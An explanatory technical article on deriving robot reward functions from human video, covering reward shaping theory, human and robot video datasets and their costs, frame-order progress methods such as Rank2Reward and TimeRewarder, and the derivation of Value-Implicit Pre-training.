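# Learning Robot Reward Functions from Human Video

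## What is a robot reward function, and why look for one in human video?

A reward function is a rule that scores how well a robot is doing at a task. A robot that learns by trial and error needs one because the score is the only way it can tell that one attempt went better than another. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand, task by task. Researchers in robotics and machine learning aim to derive them from videos of people cooking, tidying, sewing or repairing things. Their goal is a single reward function that covers many tasks, including tasks nobody had in mind when training it.

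### The learning problem

A robot arm faces a cabinet with one drawer open 20 centimetres, and its task is to close the drawer. Several times a second, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and perhaps the angles of its joints, and responds with an action, a small movement of the arm or gripper. The rule or network that picks the action from the observation is the robot's policy. After each action, the reward function returns a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy over many attempts to increase the reward.

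The usual mathematical form of this set-up is the Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A state is the whole situation, including the exact position of the drawer; an observation is only what the sensors pick up of it. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late reward count for less. The value function of a policy π then gives, for each state s, the total discounted reward to expect from there on:

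V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step is worth about 0.37 now. So a nearly shut drawer has a higher value than a wide-open one, even if neither has produced a reward yet. Value is a forecast of the reward to come, while reward scores only the present step. The two are easy to mix up, and several methods that learn from human video switch between them.

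The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is shut and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward matches the task exactly, but it is hard to learn from. An arm that starts out moving at random may go hours without shutting the drawer, and until it does, every attempt scores the same. A dense reward scores progress, for instance by how many centimetres the drawer still has to travel. Pushing the drawer from 20 centimetres open to 18 then improves the score, and the robot can build on that.

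### Rewarding the steps on the way

A well-known problem with dense rewards is that an agent can collect them repeatedly by undoing and redoing its progress. If the engineer rewards every centimetre the drawer closes but doesn't penalise opening it, the best policy is to push the drawer in and pull it out again forever. Klassen's slides cite a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

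Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from a state s to a state s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the drawer, let Φ be minus the gap in centimetres. Leaving the discount aside, a push from 20 to 15 earns 5 and the pull back to 20 costs 5, so pumping the drawer gains nothing. The general argument is just as short. Add up the discounted bonuses along any course of events, and each middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

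(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the robot started, so the bonuses cannot turn a worse policy into a better one. (With γ below 1, this requires only a bounded potential; without a discount, the potential of the final state must be zero.) Klassen gives the same proof action by action. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same Φ(s), so their order does not change and near-best policies stay near-best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the problem.

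The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how soon the robot finds it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose first guesses about each action already include the potential. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that its usefulness depends on those starting guesses and on the task's own reward. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, since a robot that had it would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody has that function before solving the task, but a rough estimate of it makes a good dense reward, and videos of people finishing tasks are one possible source of such an estimate.

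### Reward from pixels

In a simulator, the drawer's position is a variable in the program, so the reward takes one line of code. In a real kitchen, the robot has a camera image instead, and somebody has to find a way to tell from it whether the drawer is shut. For a single drawer, an engineer can attach a sensor, or a person can watch and press a button when it shuts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe the conventional reward as a distance to the target plus a task-specific success condition, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. They point out that the effort of designing rewards this way grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

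Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, say that a replacement would have to work across environments, objects and tasks using only the robot's own sensors. It would also be useful beyond reinforcement learning, for planning and for knowing when to ask a person for help. They also note a complication that the drawer example doesn't show. One picture of the result is not enough to judge a task like moving two objects apart, because success depends on how close together the objects were at the start.

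A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Closing the drawer by a centimetre changes only a few of them, while a cloud passing the window changes nearly all. Before a robot can learn much from images, it needs a network φ that turns each one into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Ideally, this list reflects the drawer's position and is unaffected by the passing cloud.

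A good enough representation would solve the reward problem as well. Show the system a goal image g of the shut drawer, and score each camera image o by how close its embedding lies to the embedding of the goal:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The reward for a step is the change in S from one image to the next. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, use this reward and split it into two parts:

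S(o′; g) − S(o; g) = (1 − γ)S(o′; g) + [γS(o′; g) − S(o; g)]

The part in square brackets is a shaping term with S as the potential, so adding it leaves the best policy the same as for the plain embedding distance. It doesn't guarantee that this distance has anything to do with the drawer. If φ mainly encodes the arm's position, a robot can get close to the goal image in the embedding by putting its arm in the right place while the drawer is still open.

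The same paper found evidence for this worry. Earlier visual representations worked well enough as input to a robot policy, but they made poor rewards when used to measure distance to a goal image.

### Robot hours and human hours

A network must see many different drawers to learn to judge drawers in general, and robots have not recorded very many. The standard way to record robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 50 people spent twelve months collecting DROID, a widely used robot dataset with 350 hours of recordings from 564 scenes. That is seven hours of finished recording per person. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanScale* that each hour requires a robot, a steering rig, a trained operator, a staged scene and maintenance, and that even a low-cost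 station costs about $20,000. By their generous count, all public robot data totals around 20,000 hours.

Human video comes from several kinds of sources. Something-Something, which Chen and colleagues used, has about 220,000 clips in its second version, each a few seconds long. Crowd workers filmed themselves acting out short phrases about pushing, dropping or covering things. Computer vision researchers made EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D to study daily life from a head-mounted camera (*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, 2026). EgoDex pairs tabletop footage with hand and finger tracking from an Apple headset, and *RxBrain* (2026) reports its size. The newer and bigger datasets come from workplaces. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* contains only factory work, and its successor, *Egocentric-100K*, is ten times as long but has a much lower resolution. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*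 (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives episode counts for robot data.

| Dataset | Who or what acts | Hours | Episodes or clips | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Robot arms, 564 scenes | 350 | 76,000 successes, 16,000 failures | Amirian and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Open X-Embodiment | 22 kinds of robot, 60 pooled datasets | about 2,000–3,000 | over 1 million | Ma and colleagues, *HumanScale* |
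| AgiBot World | Fleet of 100 robots | 2,976 | over 1 million | Ma and colleagues, *HumanScale* |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 37 people, 45 kitchens | 100 | 89,977 labelled actions | *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* |
| EgoDex | People at a table, 194 tasks | 829 | 338,000 | *RxBrain* |
| Ego4D | 931 people, nine countries | 3,670 | – | *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* |
| Egocentric-10K | 2,138 factory workers | 10,000 | 192,900 | Build AI |
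| HubEgo-100K, first release | 12,227 people, mostly at work | 10,124 | 72,754 | Amirian and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | 14,228 manual workers | 100,405 | 2,010,759 | Build AI |

Even these numbers are becoming outdated. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that pays people to wear small cameras, says its network recorded more than a million hours of video in one month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

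Filming people is cheaper than collecting data with robots. *AoE* (2026), a proposal for collecting first-person video, puts the equipment for one participant at over $50,000 for teleoperation with industrial arms, over $2,000 for headsets or motion-capture gloves, $300 to $800 for handheld grippers with a camera, and nothing for existing video. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) wrote that workers at one Chinese garment factory get an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera at their sewing machines, and that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a commentator's estimate, puts the going rate for an hour of robot data in China at 500 to 1,000 yuan.

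Preparing the footage for training narrows the cost gap between human video and robot data. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who estimates that an hour of human video costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 to make ready for robot training. The total of 600 to 800 yuan is about what an hour of robot data costs. These figures are uncertain, and Huxiu reports that such data sells for only 100 to 300 yuan, so the cost presumably depends a lot on how much labelling the buyer wants.

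That dependence matters especially for rewards. *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of how human data scales for robot learning, had about 120,000 hours of video available, but only 12,000 hours came with estimates of the person's movements good enough to use as action data. A method that needs only frames in their original order can use the larger set. It is still unclear whether a large volume of data alone will make robots much more capable. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, called the wider bet on teleoperation data and first-person video "very unproven" in an article on Scroll.in.

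### What passive video leaves out

A video of someone shutting a drawer contains a sequence of images and, in some datasets, sound, narration or hand tracking, but no robot actions. Wang and colleagues note that hands and grippers differ in shape and in how they can move, so a robot can't directly carry out even a perfect trace of the hand. The video also has no scores to mark, for example, the fortieth frame as better than the thirtieth.

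The video also doesn't record forces. A latched drawer looks the same from head height as one a millimetre short of latching, but the person's fingertips can feel the difference. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao that recognising an activity is different from understanding how a hand grips a tool, especially when the camera moves and objects are partly hidden. Developers have started asking for wrist cameras to record the moment of contact, which a head camera misses.

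Human video also contains few failures, because people filmed at their own jobs mostly succeed. About one in six recordings in the robot dataset DROID is a failed attempt. Among the human datasets that Wang and colleagues tabulate, only two are described as including mistakes, and both are small: CaptainCook4D has 94.5 hours of cooking, and IndustReal has 5.8 hours of assembly. Curation removes more of the poor footage. The pipeline behind HubEgo-100K keeps only the stretches in which the wearer's hands are performing the named task, which is sensible for most purposes but discards idle and aimless moments that a reward function should score low. A reward function learned from such footage has to score a gripper slipping off a handle without any training examples of a hand slipping off one. Because the footage is fixed, the learner can't fill this gap by trying things out, as a robot could.

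Even if the recordings included everything, down to the muscle commands, the reward would still be uncertain. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, as the large set of reward functions that fit the same observed behaviour. The extreme case, which Martin uses in a university lecture, is a reward that is the same in every state. All policies are then equally good, so the reward is consistent with any behaviour. There are endless further examples because, by the shaping theorem, adding a shaping term based on any potential to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

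Rewards that differ only by a shaping term lead to the same best behaviour, so the difference is harmless. Problems arise when rewards agree on everything in the footage but disagree on what the robot does. When a competent person shuts a drawer, the gap shrinks, the hand approaches the cabinet, the drawer front recedes from the camera and time passes, all together. A reward based on any of these would fit the video. But if the robot presses on the cabinet just beside the drawer, a reward based on hand position or elapsed time would still increase, even though the drawer has not moved.

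Ng and Russell suggested resolving this ambiguity by picking, from the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. That is hard to do when the footage shows so few worse alternatives. Varied data may also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which identifies exactly which reward changes leave the best policies unchanged, discusses earlier findings that behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity about the reward than behaviour from one. Large human datasets have plenty of variety. If some people shut drawers with the left hand and others with a hip, a reward tied to the right hand's position no longer fits. Variety is less helpful for ruling out a reward that only tracks the passing of time, because time passes in every video.

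### New scene, new object, new robot, new task

By 2022 several groups had shown that pre-training on human video gives robots better visual representations. However, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues wrote in their Value-Implicit Pre-training paper that how to use such video for "general-purpose reward learning remains an open question", and asked whether a universal visual reward could be learned without any data from the robot's own setting.

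"General-purpose" covers several claims of different difficulty. A reward function trained on drawers may have to work in a new scene, such as another kitchen with the same kind of drawer, or with a new object, such as a drawer with a knob when all the others had bars. It may have to score a new robot, such as a two-fingered gripper when it has seen only hands, or a different model of arm from the one it has seen. It may also have to score a new task, such as hanging up a towel. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, yet papers often report them under a single word. For example, Ma and colleagues' *HumanScale*, which concerns policies and not rewards, tested unfamiliar objects on physical robots but evaluated 25 unfamiliar tasks by the error in predicting recorded robot actions.

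Novelty is hardest to establish for tasks, because someone has to know what was in the training data. Chen and colleagues could hold out tasks by name because every clip in Something-Something is labelled. But the video encoder in their reward had already trained on the whole dataset, so the held-out tasks were new only to the part of the reward that compares videos. It is even harder to tell whether a task is new when the training data is thousands of hours of unlabelled video. People in Ego4D close many drawers, so a reward trained on that footage and tested on a robot closing a drawer faces a new body, cabinet and camera angle, but quite possibly a task it has already seen.

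## How can the order of frames in a video stand in for a reward?

The order of a video's frames is known without any labeling. If the video shows a person succeeding at a task, a later frame is probably closer to the finished task than an earlier one. Most methods that learn a reward from passive video rely on this assumption in some form. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call temporal structure the most common source of automatic labels for progress in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

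The assumption has a mathematical justification, which Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, set out. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step until the drawer is shut and 0 from then on. Without a discount, the value of a state under the best policy is minus the number of steps still needed. If the person in the video takes the shortest route, then frame t of a video that ends at frame T has the value

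V*(s_t) = −(T − t)

The frame number therefore gives this value function, the ideal shaping potential, with no extra work. Discounting makes the values nonlinear in the frame number but preserves their order. The argument assumes that the person never wastes time, that actions have predictable results, and that a single image shows everything relevant. A real person closing a drawer won't meet any of these conditions exactly.

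### Pulling neighbouring frames together

An early method used closeness in time and ignored direction. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained a network f that turns each image into 32 numbers. It learned from triplets of images: an anchor, a positive that should land near the anchor, and a negative that should land further away. Training pushes the network towards satisfying

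‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

where α is a safety margin. In the main version, two cameras filmed the same scene. The positive was the same moment from the other camera, and the negative was a nearby moment from the same video. Two frames a second apart look very similar, so the network can separate them only by picking up what has changed, such as the level of liquid in a cup. With a single camera, the positive comes from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negative from outside a window twice as wide.

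Playing every video backwards would leave the single-camera loss unchanged, so the embedding alone does not indicate which direction is progress. To supply that direction, Sermanet and colleagues recorded one video of a person pouring. At each step, they penalised the robot for the embedding distance between its camera image and the matching frame of that video, so the robot had to keep pace with the person.

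This worked on a real arm, which learned to pour beads consistently after ten rounds of ten attempts. The training footage included about 20 minutes each of people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, and robot arms. Sermanet and colleagues found the robot clips important for matching arms to hands. The single-camera version, trained on the same footage, failed at pouring. Its error in matching frames between two pouring videos was 25.8%, compared with 18.8% for the two-camera version and 28.1% for picking frames at random. This is a problem for learning from passive video, most of which is filmed with only one camera.

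Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, applied the single-camera idea to Ego4D, which is far larger and more varied. They took three frames i, j and k in order from one clip, plus an image from a different clip, and minimised

L = −log [ e^S(i,j) / ( e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,other) ) ]

Here S is minus the distance between two embeddings. The loss falls as the embedding of frame j gets closer to that of frame i, relative to the embeddings of the later frame k and the unrelated image. A second loss, unlike the first, depends on the direction of time. A small network reads the first frame, a later frame and the clip's caption, and outputs a score for how far the captioned action has progressed. Training makes the score rise over the clip and makes it higher when the caption matches the video than when it doesn't.

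Despite the rising score, Nair and colleagues left the use of R3M as a reward to future work. Their published results come instead from policies trained to imitate demonstrations, on top of the frozen image network. The policies succeeded 62% of the time on 12 simulated tasks, or 53% without the language loss. On five real tasks, with 20 demonstrations each, they succeeded 56% of the time, against 24% with features from CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model.

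### Counting the frames to a goal image

Alakuijala and colleagues did use human video as a reward, and for several tasks at once. Their method, Human Offline Learned Distances, has two versions. The regression version takes a frame s_t and any later frame of the same clip, treats the later one as the goal, and predicts the number of frames δ between them:

L = Σ (d(s_t, s_t₊δ) − δ)²

Every later frame counts as a goal, so a 100-frame clip supplies 4,950 training pairs. The other version learns a single-camera time-contrastive embedding and uses the distance between frames in it. Regression can in principle capture that putting a cup back on a table takes longer than knocking it off, whereas an embedding distance is the same in both directions.

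Both versions learned only from Something-Something, with about 169,000 training clips averaging four seconds, and no robot footage at all. A goal image from the robot's own camera specified the task. At each step the robot received

r = −max(0, d(s_t₊₁, g) − d(g, g)) / c

where c is a scaling constant. The term d(g, g), the predicted distance from the goal image to itself, ought to be zero. It may not be, because people in the clips often idle after finishing, so the network has to predict a positive distance between two frames that look the same. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried paying the robot for each reduction in distance, which is closer to the potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. The robot learned more slowly, possibly because differences between successive predictions are noisy.

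They tested the rewards on five simulated tasks, in most cases adding a sparse reward of 1 for success. For the two harder tasks they reported total reward instead of success rates:

- **Pushing a puck:** with the time-contrastive version, the robot took 80,000 steps to reach a level that took 800,000 steps with the sparse reward alone.
- **Opening a drawer:** it took 150,000 steps, and the sparse reward alone had not reached the same level after 2.75 million.

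On both tasks the time-contrastive version also beat R3M distances, Time-Contrastive Networks and raw pixel differences. R3M had learned from about 3,500 hours of video and the new method from about 200. Small differences in starting position, cropping or speed disrupted the frame-by-frame matching of Time-Contrastive Networks, even with demonstrations filmed to resemble the robot's scene.

The other three tasks were closing a drawer, pushing a cup forward and turning a tap. The robot learned them in 12,000 to 18,000 steps, and the plotted success rates rose only slightly faster than with the sparse reward. Learning was not much faster even with a reward that used the objects' true positions, so these tasks could hardly have shown a large benefit.

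Without the sparse reward, the robot could still close the drawer, in about 22,000 steps, but in the pushing task it moved its arm to where the arm was in the goal image and ignored the puck. An arm's position is a good indicator of how far through a clip a frame is, so a network that predicts time is likely to rely on it. Drawer opening failed in the same way until the researchers added an intermediate goal image of the gripper inserted in the handle.

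The researchers also checked how often the tasks appeared in Something-Something. It contains 67 clips of people opening drawers and 62 of people closing them, but no clips of the action closest to turning a tap. So at least one task, turning the tap, was new to the reward, though it was also one of the easy ones.

Ordering human frames more accurately didn't lead to better robot training, which makes this kind of reward hard to develop. In both versions of the method, the network architecture with the lower rank correlation on human video trained robots better. The regression models' time estimates were also off by about 1.5 seconds on average, a large error for a four-second clip.

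### Ranking frames and measuring backwards

If durations are so hard to predict, one option is to discard them. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained a network u to give each frame a score, using only which of two frames came later. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking:

P(frame i is later than frame j) = e^u(i) / (e^u(i) + e^u(j))

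A slow video and a fast one give the same labels if they pass through the same states in the same order. Training maximises the probability of the true order of the frames. A sigmoid then maps the score u(s) to a number between 0 and 1, p(s) = 1/(1 + e^−u(s)).

Such a score is unreliable wherever the videos never went. In a simulated maze with 20 demonstrations, the network gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had visited, and always moving to a higher score did not necessarily lead to the exit. The remedy was a classifier D that learns, while the robot practises, to tell the demonstrations' frames from the robot's own. The full reward is

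r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

and its second part lowers the score of anything that doesn't look like a demonstration. On eight simulated tasks, the combination clearly beat six other methods on four, while ROT, a trajectory-matching method, beat it on two. A real arm then learned six tasks, with less than two hours of practice even on the harder ones. It learned to open a drawer in 6,079 steps and to sweep every object off a table. GAIL, an imitation method that has the classifier but no ranking, never learned the drawer and left 60% of the objects behind.

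No robot in these experiments learned from human video. Yang and colleagues list the difference between human and robot bodies as an open problem, and their classifier also reacts to changes in the background. They did train a version with goal images on 20,000 Ego4D clips and plotted its scores for four other clips. The scores rose overall when the goal image came from the same clip, but not when it came from a different one. This is promising, but four clips make a very small test.

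Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, brought durations back and added a sign. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network has to predict

d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

Frame pairs appear in both orders, so the target runs from −1 to 1. Reversed pairs show the task being undone and substitute for the failures that successful videos lack. The network predicts a probability distribution over 20 bins, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that distribution and a target split between the two nearest bins. In a 100-frame video, moving one frame forward gives a target value of about 0.01, so roughly 60% of the target falls on the bin just above zero and 40% on the bin just below. Training favors short gaps, sampling a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ, because the robot's reward will be the predicted distance between consecutive camera images.

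The main tests used ten simulated tabletop tasks from Meta-World, with 100 videos of the simulated robot per task. After 200,000 steps, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. It also did better on nine tasks than it did with any of the other learned rewards, including Rank2Reward, Value-Implicit Pre-training and PROGRESSOR, or with Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. Liu and colleagues think the hand-written reward gives too little guidance before the gripper touches anything. Reversed pairs mattered most on tasks where grasps often failed. Without these pairs, the network scored a failed grasp as partial success.

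These figures come from training that also used a success signal from the simulator. When Liu and colleagues removed that signal, the robot completed parts of tasks but never a whole task in the same number of steps. The learned reward therefore made the sparse success signal much easier to learn from, but could not replace it in that many steps.

The human videos were filmed on real copies of three of the tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each. Success was low with only the human videos or only a single robot video, but much higher with both. Adding the 20 human videos to the full set of 100 robot videos left final success about the same and sped up learning slightly. So human video helped when robot video was scarce, and it showed people doing the same task the robot had to learn.

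| Study | Video used for training | What the robot results show |
|---|---|---|
| Sermanet and colleagues | About 40 minutes human, 20 minutes robot | A reward for pouring, on a real arm |
| Nair and colleagues | Human only, Ego4D | Good features for imitation, not a reward |
| Alakuijala and colleagues | Human only, Something-Something | One reward for five simulated tasks, mostly with a success signal |
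| Yang and colleagues | Demonstrations in the robot's own setting | A separate reward for each of 14 tasks, six of them real |
| Liu and colleagues, main test | 100 robot videos per task | A separate reward for each of ten simulated tasks, with a success signal |
| Liu and colleagues, human test | 20 human videos and 1 robot video per task | Much better than either source alone, on three simulated tasks |

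### When the person pauses

Suppose a 100-frame video shows someone shutting a drawer that starts 20 centimetres open, and each frame t has the label t/100. The drawer closes at a steady speed, except that the person pauses from frame 40 to frame 70. It moves during only 70 of the 100 frames, so throughout the pause it has covered 40/70 of the distance, or 57%, and has 8.6 centimetres left. The label rises from 0.4 to 0.7 during the pause, so it is too low at the start of the pause and too high at the end.

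Such labels are useless as direct scores for actions. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that the label rises by k/T over any k steps, whatever the person did in them, so pushing the drawer and standing still get the same score.

A trained network does better, because it bases its answer on the image rather than the frame number. Suppose all the paused frames are identical. Their distances to the end run from 60 down to 30, and a network that minimises squared error will predict the average, 45, for all of them. Standing still then correctly gives no reward. But the frame just before the pause is 61 from the end and the frame just after it is 29, so moving into or out of the pause position looks like 16 frames of progress instead of one. Liu and colleagues' preference for short gaps would reduce each jump to about eight, and within the pause their forward and reversed pairs cancel out. Ranking works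 best here, since the drawer positions still come in the right order.

In real video, frames differ even during a pause, because the person shifts their weight or a shadow moves across the cabinet. All of these losses push the network to use such details, since nothing else distinguishes frame 40 from frame 70. Training on more clips helps because different people fidget differently, but it doesn't remove the effect of habits that many people share, such as idling at the end of a clip.

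*UR-VC* corrects the time labels by averaging them across frames from different recordings that show the same state. If one person in fifty stops halfway, the average hardly changes. Averaging also corrects for differences in speed. A half-shut drawer might be labelled 0.5 in one video and 0.2 in another where the person then struggles with the latch. The method needs a similarity measure that already recognises the same state in different recordings. In 150 demonstrations of flattening and folding, 98% of frames had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90, but recognising the same state is presumably much harder across thousands of kitchens than across repeated attempts at one task.

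Another approach splits a long task into stages and measures progress within each, so that a pause distorts the progress labels only in the stage where it occurs. Liang and colleagues note that any mistakes in where the stages begin and end then lead to errors in the labels.

Some pauses are also part of the task. Zhang and colleagues give waiting and careful alignment as examples of long plateaus, and say that a progress model has to distinguish slow but useful work from no progress. The difference may not be visible on camera, since a kettle that has just started to heat looks much like one that nobody switched on.

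### When the hand has to step back

Sometimes a person has to move their hand away from the goal to make progress on the task. Suppose the person has a poor grip on the drawer handle, lets go at frame 50, pulls the hand back and takes hold again at frame 60. The label rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is reasonable because the drawer would not have closed without the new grip. But Liang and colleagues point out that a time-based score can rise this way whether or not the retreat helps the task. A score based on closeness to a goal image can have the opposite problem and fall during a useful retreat.

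Detours also lead to images that look alike but come from different stages. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches towards a drawer to open it and later withdraws past the same spot after putting something inside. Call the view at that spot o₁, and suppose the camera cannot tell the two visits apart:

| | Start | o₁, reaching | o₂ | o₃ | o₁, withdrawing | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
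| True steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned steps left | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

The network averages 4 and 1, so moving from o₁ to o₂, which is part of the task, appears to take the robot half a step further from the goal. A robot that plans only one step ahead would hover in front of the drawer instead.

Liu and colleagues say their method is limited by frequent back-and-forth motion, and they suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one. That helps if the window reaches back far enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up several objects, where the first and second picks look nearly the same and the event that distinguishes them may have happened before a short window begins. They recommend an explicit memory of which subgoals are finished. A longer history could also make the original problem worse, because it gives the network more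 evidence of how much time has passed.

In a video where the person grips the handle correctly the first time, reversed pairs from the approach look like a hand withdrawing, and their targets are negative. This discourages a robot from wandering off, but it also penalises a robot that must back away to improve its grip. Reversal also leaves out most real accidents. A video of someone lifting a mug, played backwards, shows a hand lowering it gently, rather than a dropped mug falling and rolling away.

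*ProgressFlip* (2026) attributes overly high scores in unfamiliar states to reversed video, and replaces it with recordings of people stepping in when a robot goes wrong. These recordings show real failures followed by recoveries. *Event2Reward* (2026) labels events directly. An interval without progress counts as a stall, and a result that the robot achieves and then loses, such as a mug that tips over after being placed, counts as a regression. Both methods address the pause and the failed grasp more directly than frame order can, but they depend on interventions or event labels, which ordinary footage of people doing chores doesn't include.

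## How does Value-Implicit Pre-training turn video without actions into a reward?

Value-Implicit Pre-training, or VIP, also relies on the order of frames, but Ma and colleagues arrived at it from reinforcement learning theory. They treat the person in a video as an agent trying to reach the last frame, and ask which value function fits that behaviour. They can find this function without knowing the person's actions, so they can train on ordinary video. Training produces a network φ that turns an image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The distance between two embeddings represents the time it takes to get from one image to the other, and a robot earns reward whenever a step reduces the distance between its current image's embedding and that of a goal image.

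The derivation takes some work, and one of its steps is questionable. The experiments are the better reason to take the method seriously.

### A person heading for the last frame

Take a clip of someone shutting a drawer. Its last frame, g, shows the drawer shut, and Ma and colleagues assume that the person was trying to get there. They give the person the same reward that Alakuijala and colleagues used to justify learning from frame order:

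r(o, g) = 0 if o is the goal frame, and −1 otherwise

If the video recorded the person's actions, a computer could look for the best policy by offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed set of recordings and tries nothing out. Its usual weakness is that the policy drifts towards actions that the recordings don't contain, because no data contradict an over-optimistic guess about them. A penalty keeps the policy close to the data:

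maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ, g)] − KL(d^π ‖ d^D)

Here d^π(o, a) is the share of time policy π spends at image o taking action a, with later moments counting for less, and d^D(o, a) is the same share in the recordings. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two match and rises as the policy spends more time on image-action pairs that are rare in the recordings.

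The problem can't be solved in this form because the videos contain no actions, and it isn't clear what a list of human actions would look like. Ma and colleagues insert a placeholder action between each frame and the next so that the formula makes sense, then move to an equivalent problem that doesn't use the placeholder.

### How the actions drop out

Mathematicians call the equivalent problem the dual. To get there, forget the policy for a moment and choose the shares of time d directly. Apart from a constant factor on the reward, the aim is now to maximise E_d[r] − KL(d ‖ d^D). Not every d is possible, though, since nobody can spend time at a half-shut drawer without having arrived there. For each image o the books have to balance:

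time at o = (1 − γ) × chance of starting at o + γ × time at images and actions that lead to o

Now attach a number V(o) to each of these conditions. This is Lagrange's method for problems with constraints, and V(o) works like a price on any imbalance at o. Adding the priced imbalances to the objective and collecting terms gives

(1 − γ) E[V(o₀)] + E_d[r(o, g) + γV(o′) − V(o)] − KL(d ‖ d^D)

where o₀ is a starting image and o′ is the image that follows o. The prices behave like a value function, and the bracket shows by how much one more step, with its reward and the discounted forecast from o′, beat the forecast at o.

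It remains to find the best d for given prices. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, list the standard result: for any quantity y, the largest value that E_d[y] − KL(d ‖ d^D) can reach is log E_D[exp(y)]. Substituting this removes d altogether and leaves

minimise over V: (1 − γ) E[V(o₀; g)] + log E_D[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))]

Video provides all the data this expression requires. The first average uses the opening frames of clips, and the second uses pairs of consecutive frames. Actions mattered only because they determined the next image, which the video already shows.

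A few months before VIP appeared, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022) derived a similar dual for goal-reaching robots in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*. They noticed that its value function could be trained without actions, and used it to plan subgoals for a different robot from the one that supplied the data. They worked with known states such as positions, while VIP applies the idea to pixels in videos of people.

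Dropping the actions requires assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose a hard shove sometimes shuts the drawer and sometimes makes it bounce open. The correct formula averages over both outcomes before taking the exponential, but a video shows only the one that happened. The exponential gives extra weight to the lucky shoves, so the value is learned as if the person could have chosen to be lucky.

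### What the value ought to be

Under this reward, the value of a frame n steps from the goal is

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

The sum in the paper's proof has one term too many, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.98. The ideal value is then −1 at one frame from the goal, −9.15 at ten frames, and −31.8 at fifty, and it never falls below −50. Discounting compresses long distances, so each step changes the value less the farther it is from the goal. The last step changes it by 1, the step from 50 frames away to 49 by 0.37, and the first step of a 150-frame clip by about 0.05.

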